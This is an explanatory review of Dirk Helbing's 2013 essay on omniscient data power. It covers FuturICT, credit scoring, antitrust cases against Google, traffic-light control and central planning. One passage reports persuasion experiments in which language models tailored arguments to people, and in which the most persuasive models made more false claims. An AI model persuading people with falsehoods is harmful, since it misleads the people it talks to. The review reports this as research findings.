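# Dirk Helbing's essay "Google as God? Opportunities and Risks of the Information Age"

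## What is the essay, and how did Helbing come to write it?

*Google as God? Opportunities and Risks of the Information Age* is a short essay by Dirk Helbing, a physicist who became professor of sociology at ETH Zurich. He published it on 27 March 2013 on the blog of FuturICT, a large research project whose scientific side he led. In fourteen sections, he warns that companies and secret services are collecting so much data about people that they may hope to know everything about them and steer what they do. He argues that a company, government or computer that knew everything and decided for everyone would harm society and also run it badly. He proposes open data, privacy and decentralised decisions instead.

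The title comes from the essay's opening lines. Helbing describes belief in a God who sees every deed, and punishes or rewards it, as one of the mechanisms that have kept people cooperating. He writes that digital technology has encouraged the dream that humans could build such omniscience themselves. Google hardly figures in the argument, and Helbing names it only twice in the body of the text, once in a remark about a data company with apparent ties to Google and the CIA, and once in the forecast that Google will soon drive our cars.

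An all-knowing authority would rely on Big Data, very large collections of digital records about people and things that computers continuously gather and analyse. Helbing (2014), in *Big Data*, defines it more technically as data sets too big for standard computational methods. Predictive analytics uses past data to estimate what a person or a system will do, often so that somebody can act on the estimate. A lender uses it when setting an interest rate based on an applicant's shopping habits. Self-organisation, which Helbing sets against central control, is order that arises from local interactions under suitable rules, without anyone directing it.

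He came to that idea through traffic. After a doctorate in physics, he was managing director of the Institute of Transport & Economics at Dresden University of Technology. He became known for work on pedestrian crowds, road traffic and agent-based models, which simulate many individuals following simple rules to see how the group behaves. Through self-organisation, cars can flow smoothly with nobody in charge, but drivers reacting to each other's braking can also cause a "phantom" jam, with no accident or roadworks to explain it. In crowds, the bad outcomes can be fatal, as when 21 people died in a crush at the 2010 Love Parade in Duisburg. In *FuturICT – The Road towards Ethical ICT* (2012), Jeroen van den Hoven, Helbing and colleagues suggest that Helbing's research on crowd disasters could make such events safer. By June 2012 he wanted to apply self-organisation to engineering. In *A New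 Kind of Socio-Inspired Technology*, Helbing (2012) argued that designers could build society's existing self-organising mechanisms, such as trust, reputation and culture, into technical systems.

### FuturICT and the billion-euro contest

FuturICT was the attempt to do this kind of science on the scale of particle physics. In 2009 the European Commission launched a contest for "flagship" projects in future and emerging technologies. Six of the 21 initial candidates received €1.5 million each in May 2011 to write full proposals, according to Swissinfo's *Big data sociology, a trend for the future?*. Two winners would each get about one billion euros over ten years. The Commission would provide half and the participants the other half, as Abbott (2013) reported in *Billion-euro brain simulation and graphene projects win European funds*.

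Steven Bishop, a mathematician at University College London, was FuturICT's overall coordinator, and Helbing was its scientific coordinator. According to Helbing, the project brought together 160 teams of scientists at 84 institutions in 25 countries. He argued that it deserved funding because humanity had spent billions on studying the forces of nature but very little on understanding how financial crises, epidemics and wars spread through a densely connected society.

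In its proposal summary, FuturICT (2012) described a system with three parts. A "Planetary Nervous System" would continuously measure the state of the world using data from social media, smartphones, public infrastructure and sensor networks. A "Living Earth Simulator" would feed those measurements into models of social, economic, technical and environmental systems and run "what if" scenarios on them. The proposal contrasts governments, which adopt policies without testing them, with engineers, who test a plane in a wind tunnel before anyone flies it. A "Global Participatory Platform" would open the data and models to citizens, businesses and officials, who could use them to explore their own questions and contribute their own models.

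A study Helbing described to Swissinfo illustrates the sort of answer he had in mind. His team, with colleagues in Geneva and Jerusalem, used the locations of deaths and injuries in Jerusalem between 2001 and 2009 to work out how violence would develop under four political arrangements. They concluded that a return to the 1967 borders, with strict separation of Jewish and Palestinian zones, would reduce it most. The study only compares options, but its advice is politically explosive, and it is easy to see why people might ask who would run the simulator.

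On 28 January 2013 the Commission announced the winners, and FuturICT was not among them. Bishop said the loss felt like a knife going into his heart. According to CORDIS, the Commission's research information service, the money went to Graphene, a project on an ultrathin form of carbon, and to the Human Brain Project, which planned to simulate the brain on a supercomputer.

### A word of warning

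When the result became known in January 2013, Helbing told the journal *Nature* that "covert FuturICT-like projects are being started in other parts of the world". The American Ceramic Society quoted the remark in its report on the contest. He said this made it even more important to continue with an open, transparent and participatory project. He did not name any covert project, so outsiders had little to check the claim against at the time. Earlier that month he had written to a German columnist that Japan and China were working on comparable things. In 2014 he mentioned a ten-year, $100 million programme at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, which was not secret, and unnamed projects in the military and security sector with budgets several times larger.

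Helbing's fullest account of why he wrote the essay came later, in the introduction to his essay collection *Thinking Ahead* (2015). He recalls that FuturICT's rejection surprised everyone. He writes that it "possibly meant" governments had decided against an open and privacy-respecting approach and might be investing in secret projects instead. If so, he thought, a digital arms race would follow. He therefore wrote "a word of warning" during an Easter holiday in Seville.

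The inference from the lost contest is weak, even with his "possibly". The Commission's choice of graphene and a brain model over FuturICT is no evidence for or against secret social simulators. About a year after the decision, Helbing himself explained the loss differently to Swissinfo. He said FuturICT was the newest idea in the field, while graphene research already had a Nobel prize behind it and the brain project had ten years of work. That seems the more likely explanation. The warning could still be right, since secret services could be building such systems whatever the Commission decided.

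The essay also partly renews the case for FuturICT. Its last section calls for a "Global Systems Science", the FuturICT proposal's name for its own theoretical programme. Both texts also compare Big Data to oil. The proposal calls it the oil of the 21st century and presents it as an opportunity for Europe, which is short of natural resources. The essay, about five months later, describes a gold rush for it among companies and secret services.

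### The objection from his own project

Helbing's essay warns against those who want to collect all the world's data, which is odd because he had just asked for a billion euros to measure the world in real time. Critics had been making fun of his project for that ambition.

The philosopher David Weinberger was among the earlier and more careful sceptics. *The Machine That Would Predict the Future* (Weinberger, 2011), his article in *Scientific American*, has a summary line about whether all the world's data, dropped into a black box, could become a crystal ball. In *What Is the Future of Knowledge in the Internet Age?*, an interview with the magazine's technology editor, Michael Moyer, he said that nobody can gather all the relevant facts and that people have repeatedly failed to recognise which events will matter. The world is also chaotic, so tiny differences at the start can lead to quite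 different outcomes. Weinberger put his hope in many models, built on conflicting assumptions, whose makers argue with each other.

Gunnar Sohn (2013), a German columnist, was ruder in *Die Antwort bleibt 42* ("The answer is still 42"). After reading a newspaper portrait of Helbing, he called the project a *Welterklärungsmaschine*, a machine for explaining the world. The title refers to the computer in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which calculates for 7.5 million years and answers "42". Sohn also argues, following the writer Hans Magnus Enzensberger, that people react to each other, that the number of variables grows exponentially, and that even a rough approximation would need an unrealistic amount of computing power. Eleven weeks later, Helbing used much the same argument against the idea of an all-knowing authority.

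Helbing answered by email, and Sohn published the reply. Helbing wrote that FuturICT was not meant to predict the future and had nothing to do with crystal balls. He described it as an open platform, not a machine, which everyone could use on their own terms and contribute to. It would make data available to the public, as schools had once made reading and writing a common good. Sohn was not persuaded. Helbing had told the newspaper about instruments that reveal feedback and cascade effects in advance, and about playing through scenarios of the future. Sohn quoted this back and asked whether these were not predictions.

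Sohn had the stronger argument on this point, because the FuturICT proposal explicitly promised to "help to predict" the consequences of policy decisions. Helbing's later answer to Swissinfo is easier to defend. He said the simulator would be something like a weather forecast, giving probabilities for a couple of days ahead but useless over the very long term. Weinberger had doubts about the plans, but they were closer to what he wanted than he acknowledged. *Towards a living earth simulator* (2012) describes a "federation of methods", and Helbing wanted an open store to which scientists could add their own models. Having many models still does not help with the problem of knowing which facts to collect.

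The more serious worry is that FuturICT would itself have become what Helbing warned of. His answer was openness, which is a good answer to the charge of monopoly because if everybody can use the data and the models, no single owner has the advantage that makes an all-knowing authority powerful. Van den Hoven and colleagues presented the project as a counterweight to private companies that were building monopolies on information. In an interview with the Madrid research institute IMDEA Networks, *We want to build a Planetary Nervous System* (2013), Helbing added that the project had no interest in tracking individuals and wanted "to benefit society and not control it".

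Openness is a weaker answer to the charge of surveillance, and may even make matters worse. FuturICT conceded in its own proposal that, without safeguards, collecting such data "would potentially enable total surveillance". Van den Hoven and colleagues admitted that anonymisation cannot guarantee that identities stay hidden. Helbing wrote in a memo that practically any data can be traced back to individuals once somebody combines them with other data. The memo appears in his blog posts of June 2013, among them *Why Mass Surveillance Does Not Work*, and was sent in nearly the same form to members of the European Parliament that April. Making more data sets public therefore gives anyone more data to combine. FuturICT's planners proposed remedies such as consent, publishing only coarse averages, deleting individual records straight after processing, and oversight by an ethics board. Nobody knows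 whether these would have worked at planetary scale, because FuturICT did not get the billion euros it needed to try them at that scale.

### The text and its dates

Two weeks after the blog post, on 11 April 2013, Helbing put a revised version on arXiv, the online repository where scientists share papers. The essay became chapter 8 of *Thinking Ahead*, which Springer published in 2015.

The introduction to that book gives the wrong year for the writing of the essay. Helbing dates the Seville holiday to Easter 2012, but the essay opens with a quotation from a March 2013 talk by Ira "Gus" Hunt, then the CIA's chief technology officer. One of the press reports Helbing cites for the quotation dates from 20 March. He also says he wrote the essay in response to a defeat that came in January 2013. The holiday does fit 2013, when Easter Sunday fell on 31 March, four days after the blog post.

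Most of the changes between the blog and arXiv versions are minor. Helbing numbered the sections and added a reading list, with items on how researchers had re-identified people in supposedly anonymous data and on the FBI's wish to monitor Gmail in real time. But one change alters the meaning. In the blog version, he complained that the internet makes recommendations about "books, music, movies and even about friends and partners". In the arXiv version, he wrote that it suggests "how to think about politics and other people". This shifts the worry from private life to political opinion, which was later the basis of the Digital Manifesto he wrote with eight co-authors.

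Hunt's talk mattered because it was public, so Helbing did not need a leak to write the essay. Hunt, a senior intelligence official, told his audience that "we fundamentally try to collect everything and hang on to it forever", and that it was nearly possible to compute on all the information humans generate.

On 5 June 2013, ten weeks after the blog post, newspapers began to publish documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts communications. They showed that the NSA was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans in bulk and obtaining users' data from large internet companies, including Google and Facebook, while its British partner agency tapped the fibre-optic cables that carry internet traffic. On 8 June Helbing returned to the blog, where he posted the Hunt quotation and a pointer to his essay and asked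 whether an "omniscient state" could create a new social order. He later wrote in *Thinking Ahead* that an informed reader could have expected a lot of what Snowden revealed, though much of it went beyond what anyone had imagined. In the essay, he had already named the NSA as a collector of all the world's data that might hope to become almighty. Snowden's documents confirmed that data was being collected on a huge scale, but gave much weaker evidence that anyone was using it to steer whole societies.

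## What does the essay warn of, and what has happened since?

Helbing begins by comparing digital technology to a God who watches us, since it seems to offer a man-made substitute. He says phones and credit cards already record what people do, and fridges and shoes soon will. As companies and secret services hold more of these records, they can more easily come to know us better than our friends and families do.

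This knowledge gives its holders power over people. A lender can score an applicant and set the price of a loan accordingly. A web service can pick the search results and advertisements most likely to work on a particular person. Someone who knows everything about us can also expose us, because everyone has a weakness. Helbing extends the saying "knowledge is power" to "omniscience is omnipotence", which he calls "a tempting idea indeed". Whoever collects all the world's data might hope to become almighty, especially if they also have tools for manipulation. Helbing goes on to argue that such an authority would fail, so his warning is about what people might do in pursuit of that power.

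Helbing's example of exposure is David Petraeus, who resigned as director of the CIA in November 2012 over an extramarital affair. FBI agents discovered the affair while tracing harassing emails that a third person had complained about. They only needed to get into the right email account, not to know everything about Petraeus, which makes the example more worrying but less relevant to omniscience. Helbing calls the affair irrelevant to Petraeus's duty. That judgement looks weaker now, because in 2015 Petraeus pleaded guilty to mishandling classified material after giving notebooks of it to the woman, who was writing his biography.

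The premise that belief in a watching God helps people cooperate has good evidence behind it. In *Moralistic Gods, Supernatural Punishment and the Expansion of Human Sociality* (2016), the anthropologist Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues asked 591 people in eight communities, from Siberia to Vanuatu, to divide coins. Players were supposed to let a die decide where each coin went, but nobody could see whether they did, so cheating showed up only in the totals. People who saw their god as more punishing and more aware of human thoughts and actions gave more to distant strangers of the same faith. This is a correlation, and it concerns only generosity towards fellow believers.

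A database would not necessarily have the same effect as belief in a god. Believers know at least roughly what their god wants from them, but people whom a company scores usually don't know which of their actions count. They can therefore hardly learn from the score how to behave better, though a lender may still refuse them a loan because of it.

### Google, the CIA and the title

This argument relies more on intelligence agencies than on the essay's two remarks about Google, which add little to it. The essay opens with a quotation from a CIA official, uses a CIA director as its example of exposure, and names only the NSA as an organisation that could become almighty.

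The essay's only picture also points to the state. It shows the back of the US one-dollar bill, with an eye above a pyramid, and Helbing's caption links the motto *Novus Ordo Seclorum* to a "new world order". The Latin means "a new order of the ages", and the seal's designers were referring to the American era that began in 1776, so the banknote is not evidence of anyone's plans for data.

In November 2017 Helbing published an article about Google in a Swiss newspaper, according to the notice in Helbing (2019), *The Birth of a Digital God*. The Globalist published it in English a month later as *Google and the Birth of a Digital God?* (2017). In it he goes through the attributes of God and matches nearly every one to a Google project. He sees Loon, a scheme to provide internet access from high-altitude balloons, as an attempt to be omnipresent, and the search engine, voice assistants and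 sensors in people's rooms as ways to become omniscient. He says Calico, a company researching ageing, is trying to make people immortal, which in an overpopulated world might make Google the judge over life and death. He concedes that Google is not yet omnipotent, but says it answers "95% of our questions" and increasingly steers what we think and do.

This is livelier than the 2013 essay and easier to criticise. Ninety-five per cent is plausible as Google's share of web searches in some countries, but not as its share of all the questions people have. The US Department of Justice put Google's share of searches in the United States at about 90 per cent. Alphabet, Google's parent company, closed Loon in 2021. Helbing also wrote that Alphabet would run a district of Toronto as an "urban living laboratory" whose residents had no say and were "like laboratory rats". Alphabet's planning subsidiary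 dropped that project in 2020 after a long public fight, although the company blamed the economic uncertainty of the pandemic.

The media scholar John Durham Peters makes a better case for comparing Google with God. In *Gott und Google*, Peters (2015) focuses less on whether Google watches people than on its power to decide what exists for them. A small change to the ranking algorithm can move a website from the first page of results to the obscurity of the fourth or fifth. Peters argues that when Google filtered its results for the Chinese government, it not only hid information from its Chinese users but changed what existed for them. He also calls the company's log of searches and clicks a new version of the Book of Life, the heavenly record of everybody's deeds. That log is enough for Helbing's comparison with a God who watches people, but the power Peters describes also depends on most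 people using the same search engine, which is why the monopoly rulings matter.

### Scores for loans and insurance

Helbing wrote in 2013 that computers already decided what we pay for loans and insurance, using data about our behaviour and that of our friends, neighbours and colleagues. He complained that machine-learning algorithms discriminate against people without being transparent or having to meet particular quality standards.

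Lenders were trying such things. The World Economic Forum (2018) described a German lender, Kreditech, that mined applicants' Facebook data for clues to their personality, and another, Branch, that built credit scores in Kenya from mobile-payment records. According to Undark, the researcher Joe Deville found that changing the screen resolution on his phone seemed to change his score with some lenders. The head of Branch called its algorithm a "robot in the sky", which recalls Helbing's title.

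It is harder to say whether such scores discriminate, and against whom. Helbing (2015), in *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution*, warned that they may put women, disabled people and minorities at a disadvantage, and so undermine anti-discrimination law without anyone openly breaking it. The best recent test, *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025), partly contradicts him. It used the records of about 80,000 personal loans from a large American online lender to compare the profits on loans to different groups. A lender that makes less money on one group's loans has probably judged that group too leniently.

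The lender made less on loans to men and to Black borrowers. Its model underestimated the risk of lending to Black applicants and overestimated the risk of lending to women. So the algorithm on this platform was unfair to women, as Helbing had feared, but relatively favourable to Black borrowers. The model ignored race and gender to comply with fair-lending law, but Coots and colleagues found that including them would have corrected the errors. This is one lender, and others may err in the opposite direction. Outsiders can seldom check, because an audit like this needs data that only the company has.

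There is less evidence about insurance. The American Academy of Actuaries (2025), the professional body for people who calculate insurance risks, began a series of papers on algorithmic bias and warned that it could lead to unfair treatment of customers. The profession evidently takes the problem seriously, but the warning doesn't show how often customers are treated unfairly.

Helbing's complaint about standards was too sweeping even in 2013. American lenders had long been required to tell rejected applicants the main reasons, whether a person or a computer decided. The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further. It classes credit scoring, as well as risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, as high-risk uses and sets requirements for data quality, documentation and human oversight. Still, a list of reasons does not show an applicant how a model weighed them.

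Helbing returned to the subject with a colleague at ETH Zurich. In *Revisiting big data optimism*, Mahajan and Helbing (2026) argue that bias, measurement error and overreliance on prediction can make automated decisions unfair, especially where they replace human judgement. Their argument is broader than the essay's and depends less on anyone wanting to control people, because a badly measured score can do harm even when everyone involved means well.

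A score can also help to bring about what it predicts. If a lender overestimates a borrower's risk and charges a higher rate, the payments become harder to meet and the borrower is more likely to default. A default then appears to confirm the score. *The psychology of fate* (2026) proposes the term "algorithmic fate" for cases in which a prediction guides an important decision, affects the person's later options, is hard to contest and has lasting effects. A film recommendation does not meet these conditions, but a risk score that keeps affecting someone's access to credit or insurance comes closer.

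This feedback loop is a more realistic danger than an all-knowing state, because many separate lenders and insurers can produce it without planning to.

### Manipulation through personal data

Helbing's warning about manipulation rests more on suspicion than evidence. He asks how many of our Facebook friends are paid to influence us, and how many are software robots. He writes that users cannot tell how much web services manipulate them because they cannot see how those services process the data behind their answers. Given the money at stake, he considers it "pretty clear that manipulation is happening", but a financial motive doesn't prove that manipulation occurs or show how well it works.

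In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), Sandra Matz and colleagues tested whether people buy more when advertisements match their personality. They used Facebook "likes" to guess whether people were extraverted or introverted, then showed them advertisements for a beauty retailer written for one type or the other. People who saw a matching advertisement were about 50 per cent more likely to buy something than people who saw a mismatched one. The campaign reached about three million people but led to only 390 purchases. Facebook's software also chose who saw which advertisement, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

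Tailoring is more likely to work in conversation with an AI system, because the system can respond to what a person says. Francesco Salvi and colleagues tested this in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). They had 900 people debate a topic online with either another person or the language model GPT-4, and gave some of the opponents basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and politics. GPT-4 with those facts was more persuasive than the human opponents 64 per cent of the time when the two were not equally persuasive. Without them, the difference between GPT-4 and humans was not statistically significant.

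*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a much larger study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, found that tailoring matters far less. Its experiments covered nearly 77,000 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Tailoring to the individual added less than one point on a 100-point scale of agreement. Training a model to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and simple instructions on how to argue raised it by up to 27 per cent. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and more of those claims were false.

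For political opinions, then, the larger study should count for more, and it suggests that Helbing was wrong to focus on personal data, because a company can persuade people quite well while knowing little about them. Neither 2025 experiment used years of people's searches, messages and movements, so a company with that data might do better than the researchers did. Small effects can also matter in a close election. But the effects found so far are much too small to show that total knowledge would give total power.

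### One company's hold on search

The essay warns about the concentration of information power, an issue that has since reached the courts. In August 2024, Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, called Google "a monopolist" and found that it had broken the law to maintain its monopoly, according to the Department of Justice. The ruling covers general search and the text advertisements beside the results.

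Google kept its position largely by paying for it. It gave Apple, Samsung and others billions of dollars a year to make its search engine the default on their devices, including about $20 billion to Apple in 2022, according to Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*. A search engine improves by learning from its users' queries, and the government argued that the default deals had deprived rivals of the scale they needed, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* explains. Data therefore helped to keep Google powerful indirectly, by improving its product, which is quite different from finding everybody's Achilles' heel.

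Judge Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), which lasts six years, Google may still pay to be the default search engine, but no such deal can last more than a year or shut out competitors. Google must also give qualified rivals part of its index of the web and some of the user data behind its ranking systems, at no more than the cost of supplying them. It does not have to disclose its algorithms.

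Helbing complained in the essay that companies lack access to each other's data, so he might welcome the sharing. But it also spreads users' information to more companies, the difficulty his own project ran into. The court left the privacy safeguards to the government plaintiffs, working with a committee of experts, and barred rivals from passing the data on without permission.

Google, the Justice Department and the states have all appealed the outcome. Google says it "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square" because Apple and Mozilla chose the better product, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. The states object that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Both sides asked the appeals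 court to hear the appeals as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

Google also lost a separate case over the software that sells advertising space on other companies' websites. Judge Leonie Brinkema found in April 2025 that Google had coerced publishers into using its tools, but in September 2026 she too declined to break the company up. Vaheesan, whose employer filed briefs supporting the government in both cases, thinks the judges left Google with the means it had used to break the law. Mulholland (2025), Google's vice president for regulatory affairs, takes the opposite view of the search case in *Read our statement on today's decision in the case involving Google Search*, saying that competition is intense and that AI is giving people many more ways to find information.

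The rulings bear out Helbing's concern that one company could gain too much control over how people find things out. But a government was able to sue that company, win and impose conditions on it, so the company is not almighty. It is still unclear whether the conditions will loosen its hold on search.

### How the forecasts turned out

Helbing wrote, "Soon, Google will drive our cars". Waymo began as Google's self-driving project and is now a separate Alphabet company. It opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to other American cities. Helbing was right about the technology and the company, but most people still drive themselves.

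He also expected supercomputers to exceed the performance of human brains within ten years, by 2023. In raw speed, they may already have done so when he wrote. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second would more likely than not be enough, given the right software. The fastest supercomputer of early 2013 could perform more than ten times that many. However, Carlsmith's estimate is very uncertain, and a computer that is fast enough still needs the right software to match human abilities. In 2023 the best AI systems could pass difficult professional exams but were poor at long pieces of work. They have improved enormously since and now outdo human experts at some of the hardest intellectual tasks, so Helbing's prediction was a few years early if it is judged by ability.

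Helbing predicted that many people would pay to have their personal data removed, which was a safe prediction because companies were already selling this service. He did not foresee that a government might offer it for free. In January 2026 California opened a website where residents can use a single request to tell every data broker registered in the state to delete their records, and brokers had to start acting on the requests in August. The law does not cover data that a company collects directly from its own customers, so it does not apply to Google's records of its users' searches.

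The essay wrongly describes Recorded Future as "apparently a joint initiative between Google and the CIA". The company was an independent start-up that searched public web pages for links between people, organisations and events. Google's venture-capital arm and In-Q-Tel, a fund that invests on behalf of the CIA, had both bought stakes in it. Mastercard bought the company in 2024.

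## Why does Helbing think an all-knowing authority would fail, and is he right?

Helbing gives four arguments against an all-knowing authority. First, the computing effort rises so steeply as a system grows that no computer could optimise an economy and a society in real time. Second, systems often fail when some people in them know far more than others. Third, people who always did what a superior intelligence told them would never learn to decide for themselves. Fourth, uniform guidance would reduce the diversity of opinions and ways of life, and with it a society's ability to innovate and to recover from shocks.

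The claims about computing, unequal information and diversity are empirical, so evidence could prove them wrong. The argument about obedience is partly empirical but mainly moral, because it would still apply to an authority whose advice was excellent. Helbing accepts that somebody could run a very simple society from the top, but asks "who would want to live in it?"

### A city's traffic lights

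To illustrate the computing argument, Helbing says that supercomputers cannot even optimise the traffic lights of a big city in real time. He gives no numbers, but suppose each junction has two settings, green for one road or green for the other. Two junctions then have four combinations, three have eight, and n junctions have 2<sup>n</sup>. Fifty junctions have about 10<sup>15</sup> combinations, which a computer checking 10<sup>18</sup> a second could check in about a thousandth of a second. A hundred junctions have 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>, and for a single step the same computer would need some 40,000 years to check them all.

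Faster computers would barely help in a place like Greater Manchester, which has 2,400 traffic signals. A machine a thousand times faster could handle only ten more junctions in the same time, because each added junction doubles the work and 2<sup>10</sup> is about a thousand.

But a controller doesn't have to try every combination. In 2006 mathematicians found the shortest tour through 85,900 points on a computer chip by ruling out nearly all the possible tours without checking each one, and that problem has vastly more possible answers than 100 junctions have. So the counting argument proves little by itself. In *Self-Control of Traffic Lights and Vehicle Flows in Urban Road Networks*, Lämmer and Helbing (2008) put the difficulty more carefully, describing the optimal control of such a network as "NP-hard". This means roughly that no known method can guarantee the best solution in every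 case without the computing time growing extremely fast as the network grows.

A city also only needs a good solution, not the best one. Five years before the essay, Helbing himself argued with Lämmer that a rule of thumb reaching "say 95%" of the best possible performance, an illustrative figure, would beat a perfect timetable for average traffic, because average traffic never quite occurs. But if a good solution is enough for Helbing's traffic lights, it is enough for a central computer too. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) adds that an optimum which takes exponential time to compute is irrelevant in practice. That applies to a market or a parliament as much as to a planner, since none of them finds the optimum.

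### Lights that manage themselves

Lämmer and Helbing's alternative lets each junction decide for itself. For every approach road, the controller estimates how many cars it could serve if it started switching to green now, and how long that would take:

priority = cars served ÷ (switching time + green time needed)

The road with the highest priority gets the green light, with a small penalty for taking it from a road that already has it. When a group of cars comes near, the whole group enters the calculation at once and that road's priority jumps. The light can therefore turn green just before the cars arrive, and green waves form along a street without anyone planning them.

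Used alone, the rule keeps giving priority to main roads, so queues on the side streets grow. Lämmer and Helbing therefore added a second rule. When the queue on a road reaches a critical length, the road joins a list, and the junction serves the roads on the list in order. In their simulations of a single junction, the first rule on its own broke down once traffic exceeded about 60 per cent of capacity, and the second on its own always did worse than an ordinary fixed timetable. The two rules combined did better than the timetable at every level of traffic.

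They also did much better on a simulated grid of 81 junctions, but the fixed timetable there was easy to beat because it had random time shifts between neighbouring junctions and so no planned green waves. Helbing and Lämmer later ran a fairer test, simulating the centre of Dresden and comparing their method with a modern adaptive controller that included green waves. Across 13 junctions, waiting times fell by 56 per cent for buses and trams, 36 per cent for pedestrians and 9 per cent for cars and trucks, according to Our World's *Green Idea*. In *Self-organizing traffic lights* (2006), another team simulated an avenue in Brussels and halved waiting times compared with the existing green-wave method.

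These are all simulations. Thunig, Kühnel and Nagel found the 2008 method promising but not applicable to realistic scenarios as published, so they extended it to handle conditions such as several lanes per signal and short periods of overload.

Still, the results show why local control can do well without finding the optimum. Each junction responds to the traffic that is there, and it can keep working if its sensors or its connection to the others fail. Lämmer and Helbing also point out that even very small networks with simple rules can behave chaotically, so nobody can forecast them far ahead. This unpredictability is a better reason for local control than the computing time. But local control still needs somebody with an overview, because each of the two rules looks sensible but does badly alone. Helbing concedes in the essay that it is easy to choose the wrong rules.

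### What Google's traffic project can do

Google's Green Light project now advises cities on their traffic lights. Google Research's *Green Light* explains that the project uses driving data from Google Maps to work out how a junction's lights are timed and how traffic moves through it. It then recommends changes, which the city's engineers accept or reject. Early figures suggested up to 30 per cent fewer stops and 10 per cent lower emissions. Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025) reports that the project covered 18 cities by May 2025.

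Boston has retimed 114 junctions on Google's advice. The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* reports an average of 13.5 per cent less delay and 20 per cent fewer unnecessary stops at newly retimed junctions, in an evaluation with the traffic-data company INRIX. This counts against the essay's pessimism, because it shows that a company with data on many drivers can improve a city's traffic from a distance. But Green Light only adjusts existing timetables, which falls short of the real-time control of a whole city that Helbing called impossible.

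The gains also depend on how bad the old timings were, as Henry Liu, a University of Michigan engineer working on a similar system, pointed out in Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* Most of the junctions in Google's early results had no adaptive lights. But local engineers can make timings worse. Google's researchers studied real timing changes in ten cities with over 9,900 junctions and found that many of the changes increased delay.

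Engineers in Manchester often ignored recommendations from Google's Green Light, which is designed only to reduce stops for cars, because they had set the lights to favour buses or to keep commuters out of residential streets. A city's lights have no best setting until somebody decides whose time matters most, and a faster computer doesn't remove the need for that decision. This is a stronger objection to top-down optimisation than the number of combinations.

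### Knowledge that stays local

A central computer would also need the facts, and the economist Friedrich Hayek thought it could never have them. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he answered economists who believed that a planning board could run an economy by setting prices and production targets. He argued that good decisions depend on knowledge of particular circumstances, such as a ship about to sail half empty. The people on the spot have this knowledge, but they often cannot put it into words, and it would reach headquarters too late. Prices let them use it without passing it on. If a tin mine fails, tin becomes more expensive and manufacturers everywhere use less of it, without having to know why the price rose.

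Hayek's argument, which Helbing doesn't mention, is stronger than Helbing's own because neither a faster computer nor a clever shortcut answers it, though better data might. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI can let companies store and copy know-how that used to stay in people's heads, and let headquarters process far more of it. For example, Walmart's head office can now work out from sales data which customers are loyal to peppermint ice cream, something a shopkeeper once knew best.

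Their model compares two ways of running, say, a café chain with two local managers, on the assumption that people invest more effort in what they own. The number λ, at least 1, says how many times more productive effort becomes when headquarters coordinates both cafés. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the share of that productivity a manager keeps when working without headquarters. As long as managers cannot hand over their local knowledge, the chain produces more if they own the cafés, which is Hayek's conclusion. Once AI makes the knowledge transferable, central ownership is certain to do better if

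λ > 1 + 3α.

If a manager alone keeps half the productivity, coordination has to make effort more than 2.5 times as productive. For N managers, of whom headquarters can keep track of only K, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and the same α, a headquarters that can follow ten of them needs a λ above 15, while one that can follow all 100 needs only about 1.5. AI raises K, so it makes central control worthwhile in many more cases. Firms were moving toward central control long before modern AI. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples.

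Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, replied that AI could just as well spread decisions out. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, he points out that headquarters have know-how of their own, and that AI could give a single restaurant owner the demand forecasts that only chains can afford today. He also questions drawing conclusions about whole economies from a model of a firm. He is right to do so, because Walmart plans inside a market. It learns from other firms' prices and loses customers to competitors if it plans badly. An authority that ran everything would have no such check on its mistakes.

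In a recent simulation, a central planner outperformed markets, but the comparison favoured the planner. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a computer planner with simulated markets in invented economies with 150 sectors. The planner's average score for losses such as unmet needs was about 0.10, against 0.27 for the better of two market designs. But the planner knew which industries supply which, and the market firms did not use that information. In a typical run, about 40 per cent of sectors had no firm. The simulation also fixed the planner's violations of rights at zero, so it could not test the danger Helbing fears most. Fernández Salguero points out these flaws and does not claim that planning is superior.

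Helbing (2015), in *Responding to complexity in socio-economic systems*, argues that central control will get harder over time because, in a networked world, complexity grows faster than data and much faster than processing power. Possible interactions do multiply quickly, but most of them hardly matter, and he does not measure the ones that do. He recommends dividing systems into loosely connected modules, which would also make central control easier.

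His doubts about data have better support. Succi and Coveney (2018), in *Big Data: the End of the Scientific Method?*, explain that four times as much data halves the error when measurements are independent and extreme values are few. Halving the error can take 256 times as much data when events influence each other and rare extremes matter, as in finance. An authority would therefore gain less and less from collecting more data, though it might already know enough to do many things well. Helbing's "never" holds for perfect optimisation, but it was too confident in 2013 about competent central management of large parts of an economy, and has become harder to defend since.

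### Obedience and privacy

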